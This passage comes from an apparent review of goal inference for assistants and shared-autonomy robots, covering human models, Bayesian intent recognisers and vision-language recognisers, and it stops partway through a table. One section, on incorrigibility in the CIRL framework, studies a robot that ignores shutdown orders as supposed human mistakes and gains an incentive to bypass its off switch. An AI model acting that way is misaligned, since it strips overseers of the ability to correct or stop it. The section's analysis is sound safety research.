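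A more direct test was to train an assistant with each human model and try it with all the others. The reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants, and the piKL models the best. This result is harder to dismiss, but the test is also biased, because six of the eight human models came from the same recordings, which gave an advantage to assistants trained with any of those six.

The success of piKL suggests that planning is a useful assumption if a model of habit comes with it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced the idea that a player seeks reward but pays a penalty for departing from a policy τ learned from human play. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty is:

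π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here Q(a) is the value of the action and λ sets the size of the penalty. If τ is the same for all actions, this is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1/λ. If two actions are equally good, the choice between them depends on τ. Such a model could therefore learn a habit, such as always walking to the shop through the park.

In Minecraft, piKL uses the tree search described above but replaces the policy head with the imitation network. The parameter c sets how closely the search follows that network. At c = 10, the model had finished 60% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for people, and its cross-entropy in predicting people's actions was 2.28. At c = 50, it predicted people better, with a cross-entropy of 1.91, but had finished only 36% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30. The imitation network alone built much too slowly, probably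 because its small errors accumulated.

In chess, adding search improved the predictions. Jacob and colleagues started with networks trained to imitate players in different rating ranges, using about 10 million games for each network. Search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900 to 1999, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100 to 1199, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more. When the search departed too far from the network's predictions, accuracy for the weaker players fell to 47.4%.

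The Minecraft models had far less data, only 18 episodes from five people, four of whom had played before. To add variety, Laidlaw and colleagues randomly swapped block types in the recordings, so that a stone house could also serve as a wooden one. Without this step, the imitation model's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.41. Five people can't represent the range of ways people build, and a larger group might change the ranking of the human models. The piKL model also plans as though the assistant will do nothing. A real builder who trusts the assistant might leave the roof to it, and the only training examples of such reliance came from the nine episodes with a human helper.

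More realistic human models may not always produce better assistants. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies with eight models of motorway drivers and six models of people handing over an object. None of the common measures of similarity to human behaviour reliably predicted which model was best to train with. Some driver models crashed in about half or more of their test runs, yet policies trained with them coped well with careful drivers. Policies trained with careful drivers coped poorly with the erratic ones. However, training with drivers that moved at random worked badly.

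These results are a reason not to choose a human model by cross-entropy alone, but they don't directly test goal inference. A self-driving car is given its goal and only has to get past other drivers, so training with unpredictable drivers can help. In an assistance game, the assistant learns from the human model what each action reveals about the goal, so an unrealistic model would train it to misinterpret people's actions. Jiang and colleagues also tested their policies only with simulated people.

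### From Minecraft to language models

*Introducing BlockAssist*, from the company Gensyn, describes its open-source Minecraft assistant, which follows the AssistanceZero setup and learns from players' actions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested a larger extension, training language models through assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it.

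Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar setup in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The simulated user and the judges knew what the user wanted, while the assistant saw only the conversation. The researchers varied only the simulated user, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. When the simulated user was a language model told to act like a person, training produced no measurable improvement, and people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When the researchers first fine-tuned the simulated user on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

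In automated tests on real users' requests, assistants trained with three different role-playing models beat the original assistant 60% to 63% of the time, with no clear gain from using a larger role-playing model. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose from 68% at 7 billion parameters to 75% at 32 billion. One reason for the difference may be that models trained as assistants play unrealistic users, which *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes as too cooperative and orderly. As in Minecraft, recordings of people produced a better human model than assumptions about them. But the assistants that Suh and colleagues trained have no separate goal head, so any belief about the user's goal stays hidden inside the network.

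*MindZero* keeps the belief explicit. It trains a small language model to watch someone and write down several possible goals with a probability qᵢ for each. Training doesn't require the true goals. The reward depends on how well the listed goals explain the person's actions:

R = Σ qᵢ · [log P(actions | goal i) + log P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

A planner or another language model supplies the likelihoods. For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities match those from Bayes' rule. The model therefore learns to approximate the answer from plan recognition without having to plan at run time. Each item on its list is a complete goal, so the list shows which parts go together, which AssistanceZero's separate predictions do not. But the model gives no probability to goals it doesn't list, and its answers can be only as good as the model of human behavior behind the likelihoods.

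In a simulated household, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way sped up tasks by 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training. The gain fell to 10.3% when the model could name only one goal, and to 5.2% without the last term in the formula, which discourages overconfidence. Considering several goals therefore accounted for much of the benefit. With 12 real people controlling the main character, the speedup was 19.7%. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash achieved 23.4% without this training, but with so few participants, the difference was not statistically significant.

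Another option is to predict the person's actions without inferring their goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only what is predictable and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To create the training examples, they had a language model read human-written code and multiply the probabilities of successive tokens until the product fell below a threshold. If every token has a probability of 90% and the threshold is 50%, the example ends after six tokens, because a seventh would lower the product to 48%.

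In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a baseline, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The method resembles the autocomplete-style assistant in Minecraft, which acted only when confident of the builder's next move and built 2.3% of the house. Code contains long stretches that anyone would write the same way, so an assistant can save a programmer a lot of typing without inferring the program's purpose. A builder's next block is rarely that predictable, even when the shape of the house is becoming clear. An assistant that predicts the house can work on the roof while the person is still building the walls.

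## Robot teleoperation: Bayesian recognisers against a vision-language model

In Minecraft, the person and the assistant each control their own character, but someone steering a robot arm with a joystick shares control of the arm with the assistant. A typical joystick has fewer axes than the arm has directions of movement, so the person must keep switching control modes, which makes reaching for a cup slow. If the robot could tell that the person wanted the cup, it could do much of the reaching itself. Roboticists call this division of control shared autonomy, and much of the research on it aims to help people with motor impairments.

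### Blending two sets of commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, divided the robot's job into prediction and arbitration. The robot predicts what the person intends, then combines the person's command with its own:

command = (1 − α) · U + α · P

U is the person's command, and P is the command that would carry out the robot's prediction. The robot's share of control, α, ranges from 0 to 1 and can change from moment to moment. After a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

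Many such systems give no help until one goal is clearly the most likely. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* uses the QMDP rule to help sooner, by taking every possible goal into account. If all the objects are on the left, the arm can start moving left at once. In a user study, people finished faster and gave fewer commands than with a predict-then-blend system, but their ratings were mixed because they had to give up some control for speed. An assistance game that rewarded only finishing quickly would leave out the control these users also cared about.

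People also steer differently once the robot starts helping. Aronson and Short (2024) point out in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* that this conflicts with the assumptions of some assistance methods. For example, a person who sees the arm heading for the right cup may let go of the joystick. A recogniser built to assume steady pushing towards the goal could treat this as evidence that the cup is not the goal.

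### A belief that follows the joystick

Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, built a recogniser that keeps a probability for each object the person might be reaching for. At every update, it first allows a 10% chance that the person has changed goals, then multiplies each probability by the likelihood of what it has just observed. One version uses only distance, and the other adds the joystick:

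P(d | g) ∝ exp(−κ · d)

P(u | g) ∝ exp(β · Q(u, g))

Here d is the distance from the gripper to goal g, and κ sets how quickly the likelihood falls with distance. The second formula is the Boltzmann-rational model. Computing Q would normally require planning, but Jain and Argall approximate it by how closely the joystick command u matches the direction an automatic controller would take towards g. They average the observations over two seconds to smooth out jerky movements.

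The 10% allowance makes the recogniser discount old evidence quickly. With two goals, ten updates without new evidence would lower a belief of 95% to about 55%.

Jain and Argall measure confidence as the gap between the two highest goal probabilities. The robot gives no help until the gap exceeds 30 percentage points. Its share of control then rises, reaching a maximum of 70% once the gap passes 90 points. With two possible goals, help therefore starts when the likelier goal has a probability of 65% and reaches its maximum at 95%. If that probability were too high, the robot would take control from the person too early.

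Twelve people who had never operated a robot arm tried the system on four tasks, sometimes switching goals partway through. As a baseline, Jain and Argall ran an older method that compares the same costs as Masters and Sardina's simplified formula for navigation. The older method usually identified the goal earlier, but it was often confidently wrong after someone switched goals. In those trials, the joystick version had a significantly better log-loss (cross-entropy).

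People finished faster with either version of the new recogniser than without help, and fastest with the joystick version. However, everyone started without help and then apparently used the distance version before the joystick version, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The same twelve people also watched recorded arm movements and named the object the arm was heading for. They were right less often than the joystick version, but tended to say "not sure" instead of guessing wrongly. Jain and Argall considered this useful, since helping with the wrong goal could be worse than not helping.

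### A vision-language model that waits for agreement

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *CASPER*, gave the job of recognition to GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. A person uses a 3D mouse to drive a wheeled robot with two arms while watching its camera feed. CASPER works as follows:

1. The model looks at the scene and lists what the person might want. Each candidate combines one of eight skills with an object or place, such as pouring into a pan. Impossible candidates, such as putting something down with an empty gripper, should not appear on the list.
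2. A second prompt contains recent images, with the gripper highlighted and an arrow showing its movement. The model picks one candidate from the list.
3. CASPER sends this second prompt several times in parallel and continues only if enough of the answers agree.
4. The robot announces the action it proposes, and the person presses one key to accept or another to refuse.
5. If the person accepts, the robot carries out the skill and then returns control.

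The first three steps run in the background while the person keeps driving. If the model is slow or gives conflicting answers, the person drives a little longer instead of stopping to wait. Some participants still found the robot slow to respond, and one said that its offer to press a door button came late.

Agreement between the answers is a rough substitute for a probability. Suppose CASPER made five calls and required all of them to agree. If each call were equally likely to choose a basket or a bag, all five would agree only about 6% of the time. But if something in the picture misled the model on 90% of calls, all five would agree on the wrong answer 59% of the time. The vote therefore detects ambiguity better than consistent mistakes. The person's key press provides a second check before CASPER acts, which corresponds to always asking in the off-switch game, so the vote mainly determines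 how often CASPER interrupts.

Liu and colleagues tested how CASPER's accuracy varied with the length of movement history it received, using recorded segments of 4 to 140 timesteps. Accuracy rose with longer histories but levelled off at about 100 timesteps, so they used that length with participants. Without the vote, a larger share of CASPER's predictions were wrong at every length. In one example, CASPER made no prediction after 40 timesteps, when the gripper was between a basket and a bag, but had chosen correctly by 100. The error rate counts only the predictions CASPER makes, so it does not show how much useful help the vote delayed.

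### When help is worse than none

Thirteen people then used the robot for three tasks in a public building. In the shelf task, they fetched a jar of pasta and poured it into a container. The toy task had five steps, including opening a door with a key card, and the door task had three doors that opened in different ways. Each person also drove the robot without help and tried two other recognisers: HAT, which chose the object nearest the gripper, and Jain and Argall's distance version. Neither recogniser could choose between skills, so CASPER chose the skill and the recogniser chose only the object.

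The table shows how often people finished within the time limit, and how long they took on average.

| Method | Shelf | Toy | Door | Average success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 219 s |
| No help | 75.0% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 256 s |
| Bayesian, distance only | 44.4% | 33.3% | 57.1% | 45.0% | 253 s |
| Nearest object (HAT) | 8.3% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 40.3% | 248 s |

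People failed more than twice as often with the two simpler recognisers as without help. Liu and colleagues attribute this to frequent wrong predictions, which people had to correct. With a time limit, even reversible errors may cause a failure. The errors also damaged trust. When the Bayesian recogniser was choosing the robot's targets, one participant worried that the robot might speed up and hit them.

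CASPER's improvement over no help was smaller, at 12.5 percentage points, but statistically significant. Participants also reported less effort and frustration than when controlling the robot alone. Their complaints were mostly about what happened after a correct guess, which could leave them worse off because the robot sometimes failed to complete the skill and left its arm in a position that was harder to control than before.

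### What the comparison tests

These results are strong evidence against choosing a target by distance in a cluttered room, but they provide much less evidence about Bayesian updating. In one recorded segment, someone was holding a jar of pasta and the gripper moved closer to a box of sweetener than to a pan. The simpler recognisers chose the box, while CASPER chose the pan, because people pour pasta into pans.

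A Bayesian recogniser can include such knowledge in its prior. Suppose the gripper's position is four times as likely if the person wants the box as if they want the pan. With equal priors, the box gets a probability of 80%. If common sense suggests a prior of only 5% for the box, the same movement raises its probability to 17%, and the recogniser chooses the pan. A language model could supply the prior and Bayes' rule could update it, but Liu and colleagues did not test this combination.

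The set of candidate goals may also have mattered. The simpler recognisers' typical errors included trying to pick up the table. CASPER's first prompt limits picking up to smaller objects, so picking up the table should not have been on its list. Giving every recogniser the same list of goals would have shown how much of CASPER's advantage came from leaving out absurd goals and how much from interpreting movement.

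Leaving out the joystick probably wasn't the main problem, since Jain and Argall's joystick version was about as accurate on average as the distance version on recorded segments. CASPER beat both on those segments by more than 10 percentage points, even without the highlighting and arrows. Both versions helped in Jain and Argall's own study, but the goals there were a few known objects to reach for, so common sense was less useful. CASPER has since been a baseline for systems that have to work out the possible goals themselves.

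### Gaze and a belief's entropy

A Bayesian recogniser can also improve by using evidence more informative than distance. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso et al., 2026) tracks where the operator looks on the screen, since people tend to look at objects they are about to use. Its network multiplies each goal's probability by two likelihoods, one for the operator's gaze and one for the arm's direction of movement. It counts only gaze fixations of at least 100 milliseconds.

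The robot's share of control depends on the entropy of the belief, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Divided by its maximum, the entropy Ĥ is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In the tests, the robot planned a path that kept this sum low:

Ĥ · |p − pₕ|² + (1 − Ĥ) · Σ b(g) · |p − g|²

Here p is the gripper's position, pₕ is the position the person has commanded, and b(g) is the probability of the goal at position g. If no obstacle or speed limit constrains the motion, this gives the same result as blending pₕ with the probability-weighted average of the goal positions, with α = 1 − Ĥ.

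Entropy and the gap used by Jain and Argall can lead to very different amounts of robot control. With six goals, the entropy formula gives the robot 73% of the control when its belief is 90% in one goal and 2% in each of the others. If the belief is split evenly between two goals, the robot still gets 61%, and the formula pulls the arm towards the empty space between them. Jain and Argall's robot would give no help in that case, because the gap is zero.

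Twenty people used the system to pick items from a box with six possible targets. The probability the system assigned to one item reached 90% after an average of 2.6 seconds, and people picked up each item in 4.4 seconds. They took 24.7 seconds with a method that weighted the targets by distance. The items lay close together, and that method sometimes pulled the arm towards the wrong one, much like the simpler recognisers in the CASPER study.

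A third method took 11.2 seconds even though it knew the target in advance, because it helped only once the gripper was near. Much of the gaze system's advantage therefore came from helping early. Participants rated the gaze system and the third method about equally for understanding their intentions, although the third method inferred nothing. Genua and colleagues have not yet tested their system without gaze, so it is unknown how much the eye tracker contributes. The 2.6-second figure measures confidence, not how often the confident belief was right.

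### Using Bayes' rule on movements

If a person is willing to state the goal, a system can use Bayes' rule to interpret their corrections instead. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The person says what they want, and the model begins the task. Such models often fail when gripping or releasing something, so the system prompts the person to take over with a joystick just before these moments. The person can also step in at any other time.

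The system treats the joystick command u as evidence about the movement a that the person wants:

P(a | u) ∝ P(u | a) · P(a)

The model supplies the prior P(a) without further training. Combining this prior with the person's input through Bayes' rule avoids a weakness of averaging commands. If the model could steer around a cup on either side and chooses the left while the person pushes right, averaging the two commands could send the arm into the cup, whereas Bayes' rule makes a path on the right more likely. In a test on one task, the Bayesian method produced significantly shorter paths than averaging.

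Seventeen novices used Assistron to rearrange objects on a table to match a picture. They also did the task with the joystick alone and by giving spoken instructions to the model alone.

| Method | Parts of the task completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 306 s |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 325 s |
| Model alone | 13.7% | reached the 7-minute limit |

Assistron was slightly slower and less successful than the joystick, but people had to steer or speak only 56.5% of the time. They reported significantly less mental and physical effort, and also less trust. Some failures occurred because the model inferred the wrong next step. For instance, when a person asked for a grape after the robot had opened a drawer, the model kept the gripper at the drawer until the person pulled the arm away.

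People who were slow with the joystick alone saved the most time with Assistron. Part of that correlation arises because the saving is calculated from the joystick-only time, so anyone who happened to have a bad joystick run would seem to benefit more. Song and colleagues, Jain and Argall, and Liu and colleagues all tested only able-bodied people. Someone who has a tremor or steers by breathing into a tube would produce different commands, and a recogniser fitted to able-bodied users could infer the wrong goal from them.

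### Learning to read intent from video

A person who prefers not to speak needs a recogniser that can write the instruction for them. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, built one called VIM by fine-tuning an open vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. From a few recent images and a list of completed actions, VIM describes the current action, such as picking up an apple, and the mission it serves, such as putting the apple on a plate. It has no fixed list of goals or skills. The training data came from 6,600 recorded robot episodes, which other AI models divided into actions and missions. People checked about half of them.

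Jia and colleagues scored each description by its similarity in meaning to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Action | Mission | Seconds per prediction on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.563 | 0.470 | 3.1–3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.581 | 0.554 | 1.9–2.3 |
| VIM's base model, before training | 0.581 | 0.564 | – |
| VIM | 0.825 | 0.821 | 0.7–0.8 |
| VIM, descriptions absent from training | 0.726 | 0.717 | – |

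Task-specific training made far more difference than replacing GPT-4o with a newer general model, and most of the improvement carried over to descriptions VIM had not seen. A wrong description can still score fairly well, because "pick up the apple" is fairly similar to "pick up the banana".

VIM's scores also show that it relied little on movement. It scored 0.776 for both action and mission before the arm had moved, and about 0.85 near the end of the action. Most of its success therefore came from the scene and the list of completed actions, which supports the view that CASPER's main advantage was a better prior. But the test episodes came from the same collections as the training data, and recorded demonstrations may offer fewer equally sensible choices than a real kitchen.

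In tests on a real arm, VIM's description became the instruction for a vision-language-action model, which took control once the operator approved the description. Over five tasks with five trials each, operators spent 34.6% less time steering with VIM than with GPT-4o in its place, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. In a sweeping task, neither GPT model produced a usable description, so the operator had to steer the arm throughout. The arm moved more slowly under the model's control than under a skilled operator's, so less steering did not always mean finishing sooner.

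VIM's main limitation for an assistance game is that it outputs one description of the mission without a calibrated measure of confidence. If VIM outputs "put the apple on the plate", the robot has no way to determine whether the basket was nearly as likely, so it has no sound basis for deciding when to skip the operator's approval.

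## When the possible goals are not known in advance

Bayesian recognisers assign probabilities only to the goals on their list, so they cannot recognise an unlisted dish, which someone in a real kitchen will eventually cook. VIM can describe a mission that is not on a list, but it gives no probabilities.

### Growing sure of the wrong goal

Suppose a robot assumes that a person is making either pancakes or an omelette, and starts out treating the two as equally likely. It expects half the items the person fetches to be dry ingredients if they are making pancakes, and a tenth if they are making an omelette. The person is in fact baking a cake, and four of the first ten items are dry. That mix is about 18 times as likely for pancakes as for an omelette, so the robot gives pancakes a probability of 95%. After ten more items in the same proportions, that probability rises to 99.7%.

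*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) credits the general result to Berk in 1966. If a prior excludes the truth, the belief settles on the hypothesis whose predictions come closest to what happens, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(truth ‖ g) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x)), summed over the possible observations x

Here p(x) is how often x actually occurs and q(x) is how often goal g predicts it. If 40% of a cake's ingredients are dry, the divergence is 0.02 for pancakes and 0.31 for an omelette, so the system infers pancakes. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to infinite families of hypotheses, so a longer list of goals does not help unless it includes the true goal or one close to it.

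A robot therefore needs to detect when none of the objectives on its list fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot infer β, the Boltzmann model's measure of the person's reliability, along with the person's objective. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down so that it will carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's possible objectives includes distance from the table. The push looks inefficient under all of them, so the robot infers a low β and treats the push as weak evidence. Suppose a push scores 4 points worse than the best possible push under one objective and 5 points worse under another, and the two objectives are otherwise alike. The push would raise the probability of the first from 50% to 95% at β = 3, even though it fits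 neither, but to only 52% at β = 0.1.

This fails when a wrong goal explains the behaviour fairly well. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may then mistake a missing goal for slight noise, and that this becomes more likely as the range of possible objectives grows. The cake is an example, because four dry items out of ten would be normal for pancakes.

### When the robot ignores an order to stop

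A robot with the wrong goals on its list may also disregard attempts to correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises this objection to the off-switch result, which gives an uncertain robot a reason to let people stop it but assumes that the robot's belief is sound. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games, and a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.

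In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. After the robot starts the risky action, the person can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. But the faulty robot calculates that shutting down is never the best choice, so it ignores the order as one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make. The robot is faulty and the true value is −50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game's expected value is negative whatever the person does.

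If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey the order, the person can secure an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can bypass the point where the order takes effect has an incentive to do so. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is also unreliable. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down every time. If the reward equals what the robot would have earned by continuing, its behaviour depends on whether bypassing the button brings a trivial gain or a trivial loss.

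Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problems as a sign error. Suppose a robot's list has two dishes, heating a pan is worth 1 for both, and someone making a salad, which isn't on the list, tells the robot to stop. The command may change the probabilities of the two dishes, but heating the pan is still worth 1 for either.

Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts the person's orders, and obeys permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the check and then always takes the bad action. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, rather than on an entire prior being right. *Core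 Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying on uncertainty about goals, by giving the agent separate rewards for obeying and for keeping its off switch within reach.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether an AI's model of what people want could be wrong in a way that no evidence can correct. Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre behind much of the work on assistance games, argued that absolute certainty in something false "should never happen", because a sensible prior would not give the truth a probability of zero. He added that people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value if the prior contained something only 0.1% different from the truth. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that any learning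 rule people now know how to state would end up far from human values.

A recogniser with a fixed list of goals gives every unlisted goal a probability of exactly zero. Russell's second reply still partly applies, because a robot that mistakes crêpes for pancakes will mostly fetch the right things. But a robot that mistakes a salad for an omelette will not.

*CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that failures to obey may often be mild. In one of its examples, a person rejects a robot's first proposal and tells it to shut down. The robot stays on to propose something else, but it doesn't carry out the rejected action. A comment with the post adds that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that the researchers who proposed CIRL never claimed to have solved the problem Carey raised. These are fair points about assistance games in general,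 but Carey's robot does not fail mildly, because it goes ahead with the action the person is trying to stop.

### Proposing goals and then weighing them

Nobody can list every goal a person might have, but a program can add goals to its list as it observes the person's actions. One component proposes goals that suit the situation, and another weights them by how well they explain those actions.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) built an open-ended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) on this principle in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. They tested it on Block Words without a list of candidate goals. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so there were between 145 and 807 possibilities.

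The proposer works like autocomplete. If the latest move left a stack that looks like part of a word, the program completes it, using statistics on which letters tend to follow others in English. If not, it considers whether the agent was clearing a path to a block underneath, and failing that it completes another stack chosen at random. After each action, the whole system does the following:

1. Propose N words.
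2. Simulate how someone spelling each new word would have acted from the beginning, and give the word the weight P(word, plans, actions) / Q(word).
3. Multiply the weight of each older guess by the probability of the latest action.
4. Resample the guesses down to N and merge any duplicates.

Q(word) is the probability that the proposer generates that word. If it generates "take" ten times as often as "fake" among the new guesses, dividing by Q offsets this by making each "take" count a tenth as much as each "fake".

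The weighing step removes guesses that look right but make no sense as plans. Suppose an agent puts I on top of N and K, which suggests "pink", and then puts T on top of P. Autocomplete may still suggest "pink", but someone spelling that word would have no reason to cover the P.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the system with 100 people, who typed their guesses as they watched. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the overlap between two sets of probabilities by their union, so identical sets score 1. The system scored up to about 0.35, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for autocomplete alone. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. The differences between the programs are small, and the researchers had tuned the system to match these same people. On problems where autocomplete suggested words that the actions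 made implausible, both people and the full system were much more accurate than autocomplete alone. This is better evidence, and it suggests that people reason about plans.

The table shows speed on a laptop and the average probability given to the true word. "Thorough" versions spend more time simulating how the agent plans.

| Method | Guesses kept | Seconds per action | Probability of true word | Standard deviation between runs |
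|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, quick | all | 7.31 | 15.3% | 0 |
| Exact inference, thorough | all | 37.95 | 18.6% | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS, quick | 2 | 0.08 | 17.7% | 21.8 points |
| Open-ended SIPS, quick | 20 | 0.44 | 17.3% | 6.9 points |
| Open-ended SIPS, thorough | 20 | 2.14 | 20.4% | 8.0 points |
| Autocomplete only | 20 | 0.001 | 14.7% | 5.2 points |

The probabilities are low because there are hundreds of words and the averages include early steps. If every word were equally likely, each would have a probability of less than 1%. In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan highlights a time of 0.08 seconds, but that version keeps only two guesses, and its answers vary too much between runs for an assistant to trust any one of them. With twenty guesses, the answers vary much less and still take less than half a second.

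Open-ended SIPS scored slightly higher than the exact inference it approximates. The score is the average probability assigned to the true goal, which can reward overconfidence, so the higher score does not mean that its estimates were better. For example, if one word is right 60% of the time and another 40%, assigning them those probabilities gives the true word an average probability of 52%. Assigning 100% to the first word raises that average to 60%.

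Letter statistics only work for spelling, so other systems use language models to propose possible goals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates 20 hypotheses about a colleague's taste in food, and inverse planning then reweights them based on what she does.

### A robot arm that revises its list

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The proposer is GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model. It takes a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals, then suggests goals in a fixed form such as Open(Oven). It continues to suggest goals while the person steers, so it can suggest putting food inside once the oven is open.

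The program requests many suggestions in parallel and groups those that name the same action and object. To decide when it has enough, it uses the Good–Turing estimate:

coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

Here n is the number of suggestions processed so far and f₁ is the number of goals suggested exactly once. Coverage estimates the probability that another suggestion would repeat a goal already seen. When coverage reaches 0.95, the program stops processing suggestions, drops the goals suggested only once, and weights the others by how often they came up. Suppose the first suggestion is to pour coffee, and of the next 19, 11 are to open the oven and 8 are to pick up the sponge. Coverage is then 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The program drops the coffee goal and assigns starting probabilities of 11/19, or 58%, to opening the oven and 8/19, or 42%, to picking up the sponge.

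Taken literally, this rule can stop much too early. If the first two suggestions agree, no goal has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is already 1 and the rule stops with only one goal on the list.

At every step, the program then updates the weights by comparing the joystick command u with the movement a that the robot would make for each goal g:

P(u | g) ∝ exp(β · (cos(u, a) + 1))

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For each goal, the robot uses code written by a language model, or moves straight towards the object if it has no such code. The program averages the joystick signal over one second to smooth it. Successive averages overlap, so the program counts much of the same movement repeatedly, which could make the probability it assigns to a goal rise too fast.

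Several limits reduce the harm this can do. No goal's weight can exceed 0.95, so new evidence can still change which goal the robot favors. The robot helps only when one goal's weight is above 0.8, and even then its commands make up 10% of the movement. The person always controls the gripper. If the joystick command points away from every goal's movement (a negative cosine), the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this into account in its next suggestions.

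The withdrawal test is easy to pass by accident, because a command fails only if it points more than 90 degrees away from every goal's movement. If five goals required movements in random directions, a command unrelated to any of them would fail only about 3% of the time. The 10% limit is probably the stronger protection, because it leaves the person in control even if the robot's list of goals is wrong, as Carey's shutdown module does.

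### Twelve people with a joystick

Twelve people tried the new system on tabletop tasks with a 90-second time limit. They also tried the joystick alone, CASPER, and SAPS, which blends the person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model. People told SAPS their goal aloud, while CASPER and the new system had to infer it. In the first two scenes, CASPER and the new system started with the same library of skills.

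The new system predicted goals more accurately than CASPER, and people succeeded more often and finished faster with it than with CASPER or SAPS. They succeeded about as often and took about as long as they did without help, but spent less time moving the joystick. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the new system, and one preferred no help. One complaint about CASPER was that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

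The third scene used tasks the system had no skills for. People had to do the whole task themselves the first time, and the system used a recording of their movements to write a skill. By the third attempt everyone succeeded, compared with about 67% with SAPS. But people repeated these tasks only with the new system, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The study does not show how much the changing list of goals contributed, because Fu and colleagues did not test their system with a fixed list. CASPER also proposes its own goals, but it takes over completely once the person accepts one, whereas the new system shares control and learns from corrections. CASPER also ran on GPT-OSS-120B here instead of GPT-4o, which may have made it less accurate than in its original study. The researchers put markers on the objects so that recognition errors would not affect the comparison,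 which made the task easier than it would be in a home.

### Inferring a dish from words and actions

The joystick system infers what a person wants in the next minute or so. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system that tries to infer a whole recipe. BALI takes turns with a cook who has stated a loose preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy". It uses a language model to suggest dishes and to score how well each one fits the cook's words and actions. These scores are not likelihoods in the usual sense, because no planner calculates how someone making each dish would behave.

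To choose its own action, BALI scores how useful each available action would be for the likely dishes and the stated preferences, looking a few steps ahead. It can also ask a question, and does so when:

H / log n > C(t)

H is the entropy of BALI's probability distribution over n dishes, and dividing it by log n gives the same 0-to-1 scale that the gaze-tracking system used. C(t) is the penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. BALI picks the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy. For example, asking whether the food should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a parfait.

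The main test had 967 runs with simulated cooks, who made 30 recipes averaging about 23 steps each. The robot did not have the list of recipes.

| System | Steps with the right top guess | Extra steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 45.4% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
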